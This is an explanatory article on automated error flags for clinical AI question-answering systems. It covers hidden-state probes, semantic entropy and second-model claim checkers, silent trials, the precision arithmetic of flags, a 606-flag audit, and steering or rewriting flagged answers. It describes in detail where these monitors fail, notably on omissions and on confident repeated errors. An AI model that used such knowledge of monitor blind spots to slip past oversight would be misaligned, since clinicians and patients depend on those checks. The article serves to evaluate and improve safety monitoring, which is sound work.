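# Acting on automated error flags in clinical AI question answering

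## What an error flag is and what can follow it

Clinicians now ask AI systems many of their medical questions, and some of the answers are wrong. An error flag is a signal from an automated monitor that an answer is probably wrong. The monitor scores each answer and raises a flag when the score passes a set threshold. A flag affects patients only through the response that a hospital or software company has arranged, so its value depends on that response and on how often the flags are right.

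The kidneys clear the antibiotic cefepime from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have stopped working needs less of it, and too much can harm the nervous system. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested six AI tools, mostly in their free versions, on three invented cases of kidney failure between July and September 2025. Microsoft Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine, a dose the researchers considered potentially toxic. The wording would have given a doctor little warning, since only one of Copilot's 18 responses in the study expressed any uncertainty.

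No monitor was running in that study. Suppose a hospital had one, and it scored the cefepime answer above its threshold. The answer is probably wrong, and the doctor needs a dose soon for a patient with a serious infection. Someone needs to have decided beforehand what the software does with a flagged answer.

### The systems and the people who use them

A clinical question-answering system gives written answers to questions asked in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can answer from what its model learned in training. Products for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI, usually search guidelines, journal articles and expert summaries first, then write the answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can fetch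 the wrong references, as Palmer (2026) reported in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* for the health news outlet STAT. The model can also misinterpret the right ones. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found no invented citations but did find errors of interpretation in answers with accurate citations.

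A study in JAMA followed about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, and 51.9% of the queries concerned clinical decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the same study, reports that 35% to 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. This matters for flagging because a doctor from another field might accept 6,000 mg of cefepime, which a kidney specialist would probably question without any help. The JAMA study did not measure whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

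### How often the answers are wrong

The base error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong before any flagging. It varies with the system, the questions and the definition of "wrong". In the kidney study, agreement with the researchers' own reading of the literature ranged from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, with a mean of 63%. The study used three deliberately hard cases and models that are now more than a year old, so its results are a poor guide to error rates on everyday questions in 2026.

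In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, results updated July 2026) measured the potential harm of errors, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know. They built 100 cases from real written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a physician might plausibly take in them. Three board-certified physicians rated every action on a scale from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three had given the action the most extreme rating.

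By that standard, 20 language models and four clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Palmer breaks this down into 2.9% to 5.4% for the clinical tools and 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a critical test. For comparison, doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

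These are scores against a rubric, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm to real patients. Their automatic grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Studies disagree on whether clinical tools outperform general models. Palmer describes a June 2026 study from NYU Langone Health in which OpenEvidence and Expert AI did worse than general models on three sets of questions. In a second study that Palmer describes, within weeks of the first, physicians rated OpenEvidence above general models on questions that the company had supplied. For questions from patients, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers unsafe. A hospital that wants a base error rate will have to measure it on its own system, with its own clinicians' questions.

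### Three kinds of monitor

Some monitors read the model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with its right answer and with a wrong one, and asked four small open models whether the answer was medically correct. They recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt and trained a logistic regression probe on it, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The check needs only one pass through the model, so it takes little compute. On unseen questions from the same exam the probes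 reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80, and they did much worse on a different exam. AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can also run before the model has written anything, but the hidden state then reflects only the question and what the model has learned about it. *HARISSA* (2026) compares the two moments and finds the early probe weak on medical questions. Both kinds of probe need access to the model's hidden states, which a hospital that rents a commercial system seldom has.

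Other monitors measure uncertainty, most often by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). A program groups the answers by meaning, so that two phrasings of the same advice count as one, and then computes H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If five answers to the cefepime question all give the same dose, H is 0. If three give 2,000 mg, one gives 4,000 and one gives 6,000, H is about 0.95 with natural logarithms. The system in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies a scaled version of this measure to lists of possible diagnoses and sends any case above a threshold for further review before the user sees it. The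 method looks well suited to dosing questions, since Hambrick and colleagues found that the daily dose from ChatGPT varied by 469% on average when one person repeated an identical prompt. But if the model repeats the same error every time, the answers agree and H is 0. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to get wrong with confidence, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

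A third approach uses a second model to check the first model's answer against sources. The checker begins by splitting the answer into single claims. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) requires each claim to state exactly one checkable proposition and make sense without the rest of the answer. It checks only claims about general medical knowledge, because no textbook can confirm a fact about a particular patient, so it would miss a misread creatinine value. The checker then looks for support for each claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks in order whether the claim has a citation, whether the quoted words occur in the cited document, and whether those words alone fully support the claim. Simple text matching can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but deciding whether it supports the claim takes a model's judgement, which can be poor. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements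 about chest radiographs* (2026), language models with no special training accepted about 83% of statements that agreed with the patient's report but whose citation did not support them, compared with about 17% for models trained for the task.

Omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, are a problem for all of these methods. A claim checker has nothing to check when the answer never mentions a test the patient needs. Mishra and colleagues trained their probes on exam answers that were either right or wrong, and nobody has shown that the probes respond to a plan whose only fault is an omission. A second model that reviews the whole plan is more likely to detect an omission. Wu and colleagues tested such reviewers, but used them to revise plans rather than flag them. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and reviewing a different model's work beat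 self-review by 2.6 percentage points on their main score.

### What a flag can trigger

The least intrusive response is to log the flag and show the answer unchanged. Logging protects no one at the time, but it builds a record that experts can later compare with the true errors. When a system flags answers to real questions without showing users the flags, engineers call it shadow mode and clinical researchers often call it a silent trial.

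The software can also try to correct the answer before the doctor sees it, for instance by having a model redo the cefepime dose using a drug reference. Or it can withhold the answer, which research on AI models calls abstention. The doctor then learns only that no reliable answer is available and turns to the pharmacy or a handbook. By its own account, OpenEvidence already does something somewhat similar. The company says its tool will not answer a query without concrete evidence, according to the market research firm eMarketer.

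Routing sends the flagged answer to another person or system for a check. A pharmacist could review the cefepime dose and release, change or reject it, if one is free and the patient can wait. Doximity, a competitor of OpenEvidence, has physician specialists review some of its AI answers under the name PeerCheck.

The remaining choice is to show the answer with a warning and let the doctor decide. OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade, launched in July 2026, looks similar on the screen because it puts a letter grade on an individual answer. Palmer reports that the grade reflects factors such as study design and the strength of the results. This differs from the probability of error, because an answer can be right despite weak evidence or misstate a very good trial.

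A hospital can respond to different flags in different ways. For example, it might send flagged questions about dangerous drugs to a pharmacist and only log the rest.

### The four outcomes of flagging

Any response to a flag will affect some right answers as well as wrong ones, because no monitor separates them perfectly. For example, a hospital's clinicians might receive 1,000 AI answers a day, of which 50 are wrong. These numbers, and the monitor's performance below, are invented for illustration. Later sections use the same example.

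Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags. At a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and misses the other 10. Specificity is the share of right answers that it does not flag. At a specificity of 90%, it passes 855 of the 950 right answers and raises false alarms on the other 95.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40 correct flags | 95 false alarms | 135 |
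| No flag | 10 missed errors | 855 correctly left alone | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Flag precision, also called positive predictive value, is the probability that a flagged answer is wrong. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flags are false alarms. The monitor flags 80% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones, but right answers are 19 times as common, so more of them are flagged.

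The same monitor can therefore look good in one hospital and bad in another. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a larger share of flags will be false when the underlying system makes fewer errors. For example, precision would be about 19% if 2.9% of answers were wrong and about 72% if 24.6% were, the two ends of the NOHARM range.

The example also assumes a fairly accurate monitor. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would classify 85% correctly. The probes of Mishra and colleagues averaged 73%, even with the best threshold for each probe.

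An unflagged answer is safer than an average one, but it can still be wrong. Ten of the 865 unflagged answers are wrong, about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all answers before flagging, and those ten reach the doctor without a flag.

The effect of the 95 false alarms depends on how the hospital responds to flags. If it only logs them, clinicians are unaffected. If it withholds flagged answers, doctors don't receive 95 correct answers a day, some of which will have been urgent. If it routes flagged answers to a pharmacist or a specialist, those reviewers make 95 unnecessary checks on top of the 40 useful ones. Warnings spread the extra work across all the doctors who read them, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to respond less to the true ones, a decline known as alert fatigue.

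## Measuring the flags before clinicians see them

A hospital can measure how well its monitor works before clinicians see any flags by running it silently. It runs the monitor on real questions, records every score, shows the answers as before, and later asks experts to judge a sample of them. Clinical researchers already test other AI tools this way. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model for six months in 2024 to predict how long heart patients would stay. The hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions where clinicians could not see them, then compared them with the actual lengths of stay. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how NHS researchers ran a chest X-ray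 tool silently and used the findings to choose its settings and prepare its safety case. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests the same step for language models that check clinical text.

Silent trials have no standard protocol. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), Tikhomirov and colleagues found no clear guidelines and large differences in methods and measures, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

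Great Ormond Street could also check its predictions against the true length of stay, which was in the record once patients went home. A hospital testing error flags will have no record of whether an AI answer about cefepime was right, so clinicians have to judge the answers themselves. Their time is likely to be the main resource the test requires.

### The procedure

The software should store each question and answer, any sources it retrieved, the monitor's raw score and the versions of both models. The raw score lets the hospital try out any threshold later on the same data. The versions matter because an update to either model can change the results.

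The hospital needs to define "wrong" in writing before anyone looks at the scores. The definition should settle, for example, whether an answer is wrong if it follows last year's guideline, or if it is accurate but leaves out a test. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies of medical question answering by language models, recommends that researchers fix their outcomes in advance. It also recommends hiding the source of each answer from evaluators, because their beliefs about a technology can influence their ratings. A flag could have a similar effect, since a reviewer who sees one will probably search harder for an error. Reviewers should therefore get flagged and unflagged answers mixed together, with no scores attached.

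A random sample is the simplest, but it contains few wrong answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 wrong ones. A monitor that flagged 16 of those would have a measured sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%.

Sampling flagged answers more heavily makes better use of the reviewers. The example hospital, with 1,000 answers a day, would collect 10,000 answers and about 1,350 flags in ten days. Suppose clinicians review 200 flagged answers and find 59 wrong, then review 400 unflagged answers and find 5 wrong. Each group has to be scaled back up to its real size:

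- errors caught: 59/200 × 1,350 ≈ 398
- errors missed: 5/400 × 8,650 ≈ 108
- sensitivity: 398 / (398 + 108) ≈ 79%

The same method gives a specificity of about 90%. Flag precision is 59 of 200 in the first group, or about 30%, and this estimate is fairly reliable. The sensitivity estimate is much less reliable because it depends on the 5 missed errors the reviewers found. If they had found 2, it would be 90%, and if they had found 9, it would be 67%. Extra reviewing time is therefore usually best spent on unflagged answers. A hospital with few questions may need months to gather enough data, and *The silent trial* advises choosing a clinical team with enough patients to do so in a reasonable time. The review can continue on a smaller scale after launch.

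### What AUROC leaves out

Research papers seldom report results in this form. Most give an AUROC, which summarizes how well the monitor ranks answers across all possible thresholds, but a hospital uses only one or a few. AUROC gives equal weight to thresholds that no hospital would choose, such as one that flags half of all answers, and it treats a missed overdose like any other missed error.

A checker can therefore have a good AUROC and still miss many errors in use. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran a second-model checker on 300 clinical texts, some containing an error that physicians had labelled. Its AUROC was 0.811. With the threshold set so that 10% of correct texts raised a false alarm, it caught 51.3% of the texts with errors.

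The example monitor catches 80% of wrong answers at the same false-alarm rate, which requires an AUROC of about 0.93. This estimate assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is then d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and sensitivity at 90% specificity is Φ(d − 1.28), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.811 gives a sensitivity of 49%, close to what Fox and colleagues measured.

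### Why a better model makes the flags look worse

AUROC also leaves out the base error rate, which has a large effect on flag precision:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose the example hospital switches to a better model and the share of wrong answers falls from 5% to 1%. The monitor still has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 answers, 10 are now wrong and the monitor flags 8 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 right answers. Precision falls from 30% to about 7%, so a clinician has to check about 13 flags to find one error, instead of three or four.

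Patients are better off, since missed errors fall from 10 a day to 2. But the monitor's precision also falls, so the clinicians who handle its flags will probably trust it less. To restore 30% precision without losing sensitivity, the hospital would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2%.

The table applies both calculations to monitors of different quality, always at 90% specificity.

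| AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision if 5% of answers are wrong | Precision if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 37% | 16% | 4% |
| 0.85 | 57% | 23% | 5% |
| 0.93 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

This problem is easy to miss on test sets because they usually contain many errors. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 86% for a probe on one model. In that test 36.4% of the items were wrong, so the probe must also have flagged about 48% of the correct ones. If 5% of the items were wrong, the same probe at the same threshold would flag half of all items, and about 9% of its flags would be correct.

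### Accuracy on medical questions

The PULSE probe scores single steps in a model's written reasoning rather than whole answers. It measures how far and in what direction the model's hidden state moves from each layer to the next. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that these movements were more erratic when a step contained a factual error. They trained the probe on about 1,200 medical exam questions and tested it with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. AUROC was 0.74 and 0.75 on new questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and 0.73 and 0.79 on biology questions from a different test, for which the probe was not retrained. Scores based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words reached only 0.53 to 0.63 on MedMCQA.

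Other probes for medical material score in a similar range. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports 0.77 to 0.86 across several models. For questions about medical images, *MAGIC* (2026) reports 0.69 to 0.89, depending on the model and question set. Based on the table above, a monitor in the middle of these ranges would catch about half of wrong answers at a 10% false-alarm rate.

Averages like these can hide large differences between specialties. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models and three from OpenAI on 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties. They mostly used semantic entropy, computed from ten answers to each question, which did best among the standard measures they compared. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology, 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and 0.50 in speech-language pathology. The monitor was therefore no better than guessing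 in speech-language pathology, where errors were most common and the model chose the right one of four options only 31% of the time. Some of these figures are uncertain. The 0.90 in cardiology, for example, depends on roughly 15 wrong answers, because GPT-4.1 got about 89% of the 145 questions right.

Testoni and Calixto also found that more accurate models were not always easier to monitor. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model they tested, got only about half of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions right, but its semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of any other open model. Some larger models were confident about the few questions they got wrong. If that pattern holds for newer systems, an upgrade could lower sensitivity as well as the base error rate, and precision would then fall further than the formula predicts with sensitivity held fixed. Repeating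 the silent run after an upgrade is the only way to find out.

Generating ten extra answers per question takes time and money. For two models that write out their reasoning, Testoni and Calixto tried a cheaper signal based on the length of the reasoning, the number of self-directed questions in it, and the number of times "Wait" appeared. A simple regression on these three counts performed nearly as well as semantic entropy in the common specialties, but in the less common ones it worked well for only one of the two models.

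### Do probes carry over to new questions?

A hospital would have to train its probe on questions with known answers, then use it on whatever clinicians ask. Mishra and colleagues' probes did much worse on a second medical exam, while PULSE still performed well on biology questions. The studies that test this transfer more directly used general-knowledge questions and small models.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 questions to compute the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers. This difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and answers further along it are more likely to be right. The method reached an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the model's word probabilities. But directions computed from different kinds of task were almost at right angles to each other, so a direction learned on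 science questions worked on similar subjects but failed on questions about common misconceptions. If medicine is similar, a direction learned on exam questions about diagnosis might not work for questions about doses.

A probe may also fail because it learned a shortcut. If wrong answers in the training set tend to be longer, for example, it can score well by measuring length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether that word was accurate. Because every answer appeared with both words, its length and style could not predict which word was accurate. Probes trained this way, only on trivia questions, scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one unseen set and 0.57 to 0.68 on another about obscure subjects. They beat ordinary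 probes in five of six comparisons, though the lowest score, 0.57, is close to guessing.

In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) got better results by combining hidden states with word probabilities, attention patterns and the contributions of individual layers. On three unseen sets of questions, their detector scored 0.81 to 0.92 when the model answered from memory and 0.90 to 0.95 when it had been given relevant passages. The detector beat nearly all of 23 other methods, although its lead on the unseen sets was not statistically significant when the model answered from memory. The figures with passages are more relevant to clinical products that search before they answer.

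In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) doubt that access to hidden states adds much. They asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it said yes every time, though half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" achieved 0.89 without it. The probe's advantage shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as models grew to 8 billion parameters. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, matched or beat the probes.

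Liu and colleagues also tested classifiers that used only the text. These came within a few points of their detector on familiar kinds of question but fell well behind it on the hardest unseen kinds. Text features may have done so well in the study by Villuri and colleagues because its new synthetic logic problems closely resembled the old ones.

The evidence on repeated sampling is just as mixed. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), no sampling method exceeded 0.55, and probes scored at least 0.367 higher in every comparison. In tests by Liu and colleagues, semantic entropy scored 0.76 to 0.92 on unseen questions answered from memory, and a related sampling method outscored their detector on one set. Published rankings are therefore a weak basis for choosing a monitor. A hospital can use a silent run to score the same answers with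 several monitors. These should include a trivial one, such as answer length, because a complex monitor that can't beat it isn't worth buying.

### An audit of 606 flags

Second-model checkers can work with any commercial system, since they need only the text of the answer. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined one in detail in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They wrote 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, 100 of them about patients from published case reports. GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences, without retrieved text. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. If a passage contradicted the claim, the checker flagged the claim and GPT-5.4 rewrote it, up to three times.

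The researchers ran every question three times under each of four versions of the search, for a total of 1,920 runs. The checker flagged 606 claims on its first pass, and the researchers audited every one by hand. A practising internist reviewed each claim they had classed as a genuine error.

| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Genuine error that contradicted the guideline | 284 |
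| Correct claim, flagged by mistake | 235 |
| Claim supported by another source and not contradicted by the guidelines | 50 |
| Claim that followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Flag precision was 45% to 51%, depending on the search method. The best method searched only the relevant section of the right guideline, which requires knowing in advance which section a question concerns. A hospital might count the 37 claims from other guideline versions as errors, particularly where the version was out of date, which would raise precision to about 53% overall.

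The 606 flags cover 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were genuine errors. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of those 59. Combining three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%, because each run caught different errors. Only about 12% of the errors caught were flagged in all three. Three runs cost a few cents per question. But combining runs also adds false flags. Across all runs and search versions, only 37% of the distinct flagged claims were errors.

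Even the recall (sensitivity) of 71% to 80% is probably too high, because its denominator contains only errors in questions that the checker had flagged in at least one run. To estimate how many errors were missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts and found 5 wrong. Eleven of the 100 came from a small group that a second checker had disputed. After weighting for this, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. One of the wrong claims gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

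If 3.2% of the 14,274 claims the checker accepted were wrong, it missed about 450 errors. It caught 284, so its sensitivity was roughly 39%, though the confidence interval runs from 23% to 75%. These figures also suggest that about 5% of all claims were wrong and that the checker flagged only about 2% of the acceptable ones. That false-alarm rate is much lower than the example hospital's, but half the flags were still false.

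Checking the flags with a second model helped somewhat. Given the same passages, GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 genuine errors, but also 113 of the 235 mistaken flags. Keeping only the flags that both models supported would raise precision to about 61% and lose 18% of the errors caught. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have repeated some of the same mistakes when checking the flags.

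Rewriting properly corrected 38 of the 59 distinct errors. But it also made 15 distinct correct claims wrong, because the checker had mistakenly flagged them and the model tried to fix them. The final answers contained 49 genuine errors that the checker was still flagging, and correction had introduced 17 of them.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error and that the process cut hallucinated content about tenfold. Both figures cover only errors that the checker flagged. The checker accepted about seven claims per answer, and 3.2% of those claims were wrong. If these errors were spread evenly, perhaps a fifth of the answers contained an error that the checker had missed. The study's other main weakness is that one internist made all the clinical judgements.

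### Flagging a claim or a whole answer

Masimov and colleagues flagged individual claims, whereas Testoni and Calixto's measures give one score for the whole answer. A hospital has to choose between the two approaches, and it cannot compare their results. If 5% of claims are wrong and a typical answer contains eight, about a third of answers contain at least one wrong claim, assuming that errors fall independently. Under the same assumptions, a checker that wrongly flags 2% of correct claims would raise a false alarm on about 15% of entirely correct answers.

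A flag on a specific claim is more useful to the person who acts on it than a flag on the whole answer. A pharmacist who sees that the cefepime dose is in doubt can check that number instead of rereading everything. Claim flags also let the hospital treat a doubtful dose differently from a doubtful publication date. But to withhold or route an answer, the software has to make one decision about the whole answer, so it needs a rule for combining the claim flags. The simplest rule is to flag any answer that contains a flagged claim, but this produces the most false alarms. If reviewers in a silent run mark each claim and then judge the whole answer, the hospital can test several rules on the same data.

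Some answers are wrong as a whole although every claim in them is right, because they leave out something important.

### Why omissions are harder to detect

Fox and colleagues measured this weakness on notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound and a flawed version, and compared eight designs of second-model checker. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On single notes, the best of the designs that gave a score caught 8.3% of omissions and falsely flagged 6.5% of sound notes.

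This is probably because an omission leaves the checker no text to compare with the source. Rewording the instructions or asking eight times did not solve the problem. The checker did better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of omissions with false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes, and another caught 36.9% with false alarms on 6.2%. Both failed when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. The lead author works at Composo, whose own checker was among those tested. It scored 52% on omissions, no better than the rest.

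Question answering is likely to be harder still. A model can list the facts of a consultation from its transcript, but a clinician's question comes with no record of what the answer should include. That list would have to come from a guideline or an expert, as it did for Wu and colleagues. More than 80% of the severe errors in their study were omissions. With that mix, a checker that caught half of false statements and 8% of omissions would catch only about one severe error in six.

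Reviewers in a silent run can also miss omissions if they only look for mistakes in the AI's answer. To help prevent this, the hospital can have them write down what a safe answer must contain before they see the AI's answer. It can then report the flags' sensitivity separately for false statements and omissions.

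## Correcting, withholding or passing on a flagged answer

After a silent run, a hospital knows roughly how often its flags are right and can decide what they should trigger. It can correct the answer, withhold it or route it to a reviewer, all before the clinician relies on it. Correction needs a method that fixes more answers than it breaks. Withholding is easy to build, but the clinician then has to find the answer elsewhere. Routing takes up the time of reviewers, who usually have other work.

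### Correction by steering the model

Since a probe can read a model's hidden state, a next step is steering, which means changing that state so that the model writes a better answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four versions of steering on medical triage, where the model must decide whether a message about a patient describes a danger that needs action.

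The study used 400 cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these contained a hazard such as an overdose, a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. The models replied in free text, and a reply counted as catching the hazard if a keyword search found a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". By this count Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, caught 65 of the 144 hazards and missed 79.

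A logistic regression probe on Qwen's hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The hidden states therefore seemed to contain information about hazards that the model's replies did not reflect, and steering was an attempt to make the replies reflect it.

One method used a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers overrode the 20 concepts most linked to each type of hazard. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the hidden state into thousands of simpler features, and held the 20 features most associated with hazards at a chosen level. Activation patching and "truthfulness separator vector" steering are nearly the same operation, applied at neighbouring layers. Both take the average difference between the hidden states for caught and missed hazards and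 add a multiple of it to Qwen's hidden state as it writes.

| Method, at its best setting | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Overriding random concepts, for comparison (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fixing autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
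| Truthfulness separator vector (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Basu and colleagues' tests, random concepts did about as well as the relevant ones, so the concept method probably just disturbed the model. The autoencoder had 3,695 features associated with hazards, yet fixing the top 20 changed no verdict. The best method had a net gain of 15 cases and left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the same strength, but at half the strength a random direction fixed 3 hazards and broke 9, so the gain is probably more than noise.

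These counts cover only the 144 hazards. A model pushed towards raising the alarm may also raise more false alarms among the 256 benign cases, but the paper gives no figure for these.

### What the probe detected

The AUROC of 0.982 is for detecting hazards in the patient's message, not errors in the model's reply. The nearest figure for errors is 0.814, for separating the hazards Qwen missed from those it caught. Basu and colleagues describe no held-out test for this figure. They computed the direction from 144 cases, with 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, so some of the separation could be due to chance.

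Even the 0.982 may overstate the probe's performance, because the published probe scores pool the physician's cases with the real messages. Two thirds of the physician's cases contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the real messages, so a probe that only separated the two sets would score about 0.83.

The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the information encoded in the model and its output. It gets this figure by subtracting Qwen's sensitivity of 45% from the probe's AUROC of 98%, but these are different measures. A fairer comparison would use the probe's sensitivity at Qwen's false-alarm rate of 16%. If the probe's scores for positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, that sensitivity is about 97%, which leaves a gap of about 52 points.

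But the keyword search created part of the gap. It missed replies that gave urgent advice in the third person, such as telling a care coordinator to contact the patient's provider. With a better parser, Qwen's baseline sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%. Basu and colleagues argue that the original parser treated steered and unsteered replies alike and so did not bias the comparison. Its errors still affect the count of repairs, because about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed were not missed, and some of the 19 replies counted as fixed may have changed only in wording.

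Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to flag likely errors for human review instead of steering the model, though they did not test this. In triage, a system could compare the probe's score with the model's reply. If the probe scores a message as dangerous and the reply recommends nothing urgent, one of them is wrong and a nurse should review the case. This works only if the danger is visible in the message. A probe that detects dangerous situations could not determine whether 2,000 or 6,000 mg of cefepime is the right dose.

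### When correction does more harm than good

Steering, like probing, needs access to the model's internals. A hospital without that access can still ask a model to rewrite flagged answers, but any method of correction will make wrong some of the correct answers that the monitor flags by mistake. Whether correction helps overall depends on the flags' precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong.

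The best steering method fixes 24% of the wrong answers it receives and breaks 6% of the right ones. In the example hospital, 40 of the 135 flagged answers are wrong and 95 are right. At those rates, correction would fix about 10 answers and break about 6. After the switch to a better model, 8 wrong answers and 99 right ones are flagged. Correction would then fix about 2 and break about 6, so patients would be better off without it.

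Automatic correction fixes as many answers as it breaks when flag precision equals b / (f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers that the method fixes and b is the share of right answers that it breaks. This break-even precision is about 20% for these rates and about 19% for the rewriting loop of Masimov and colleagues, which fixed 38 distinct errors and broke 15 correct claims. The agreement is partly luck, since the tasks were very different, and the formula treats every error as equally serious. Still, the results suggest that a hospital should not use automatic correction when fewer than about one in five flags is right.

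A corrected answer also looks error-free, and if the software removes the flag after rewriting, any new error reaches the doctor without warning. The software should therefore run the monitor again and store both versions. If the correction changes something like a drug dose, the software should send the change to a pharmacist before showing it to the doctor.

### Withholding and the share of questions answered

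Withholding a flagged answer cannot introduce a new error, but it leaves some questions unanswered. Researchers have studied this trade-off for decades under the name selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should refuse to decide, given the penalties for an error and for a refusal.

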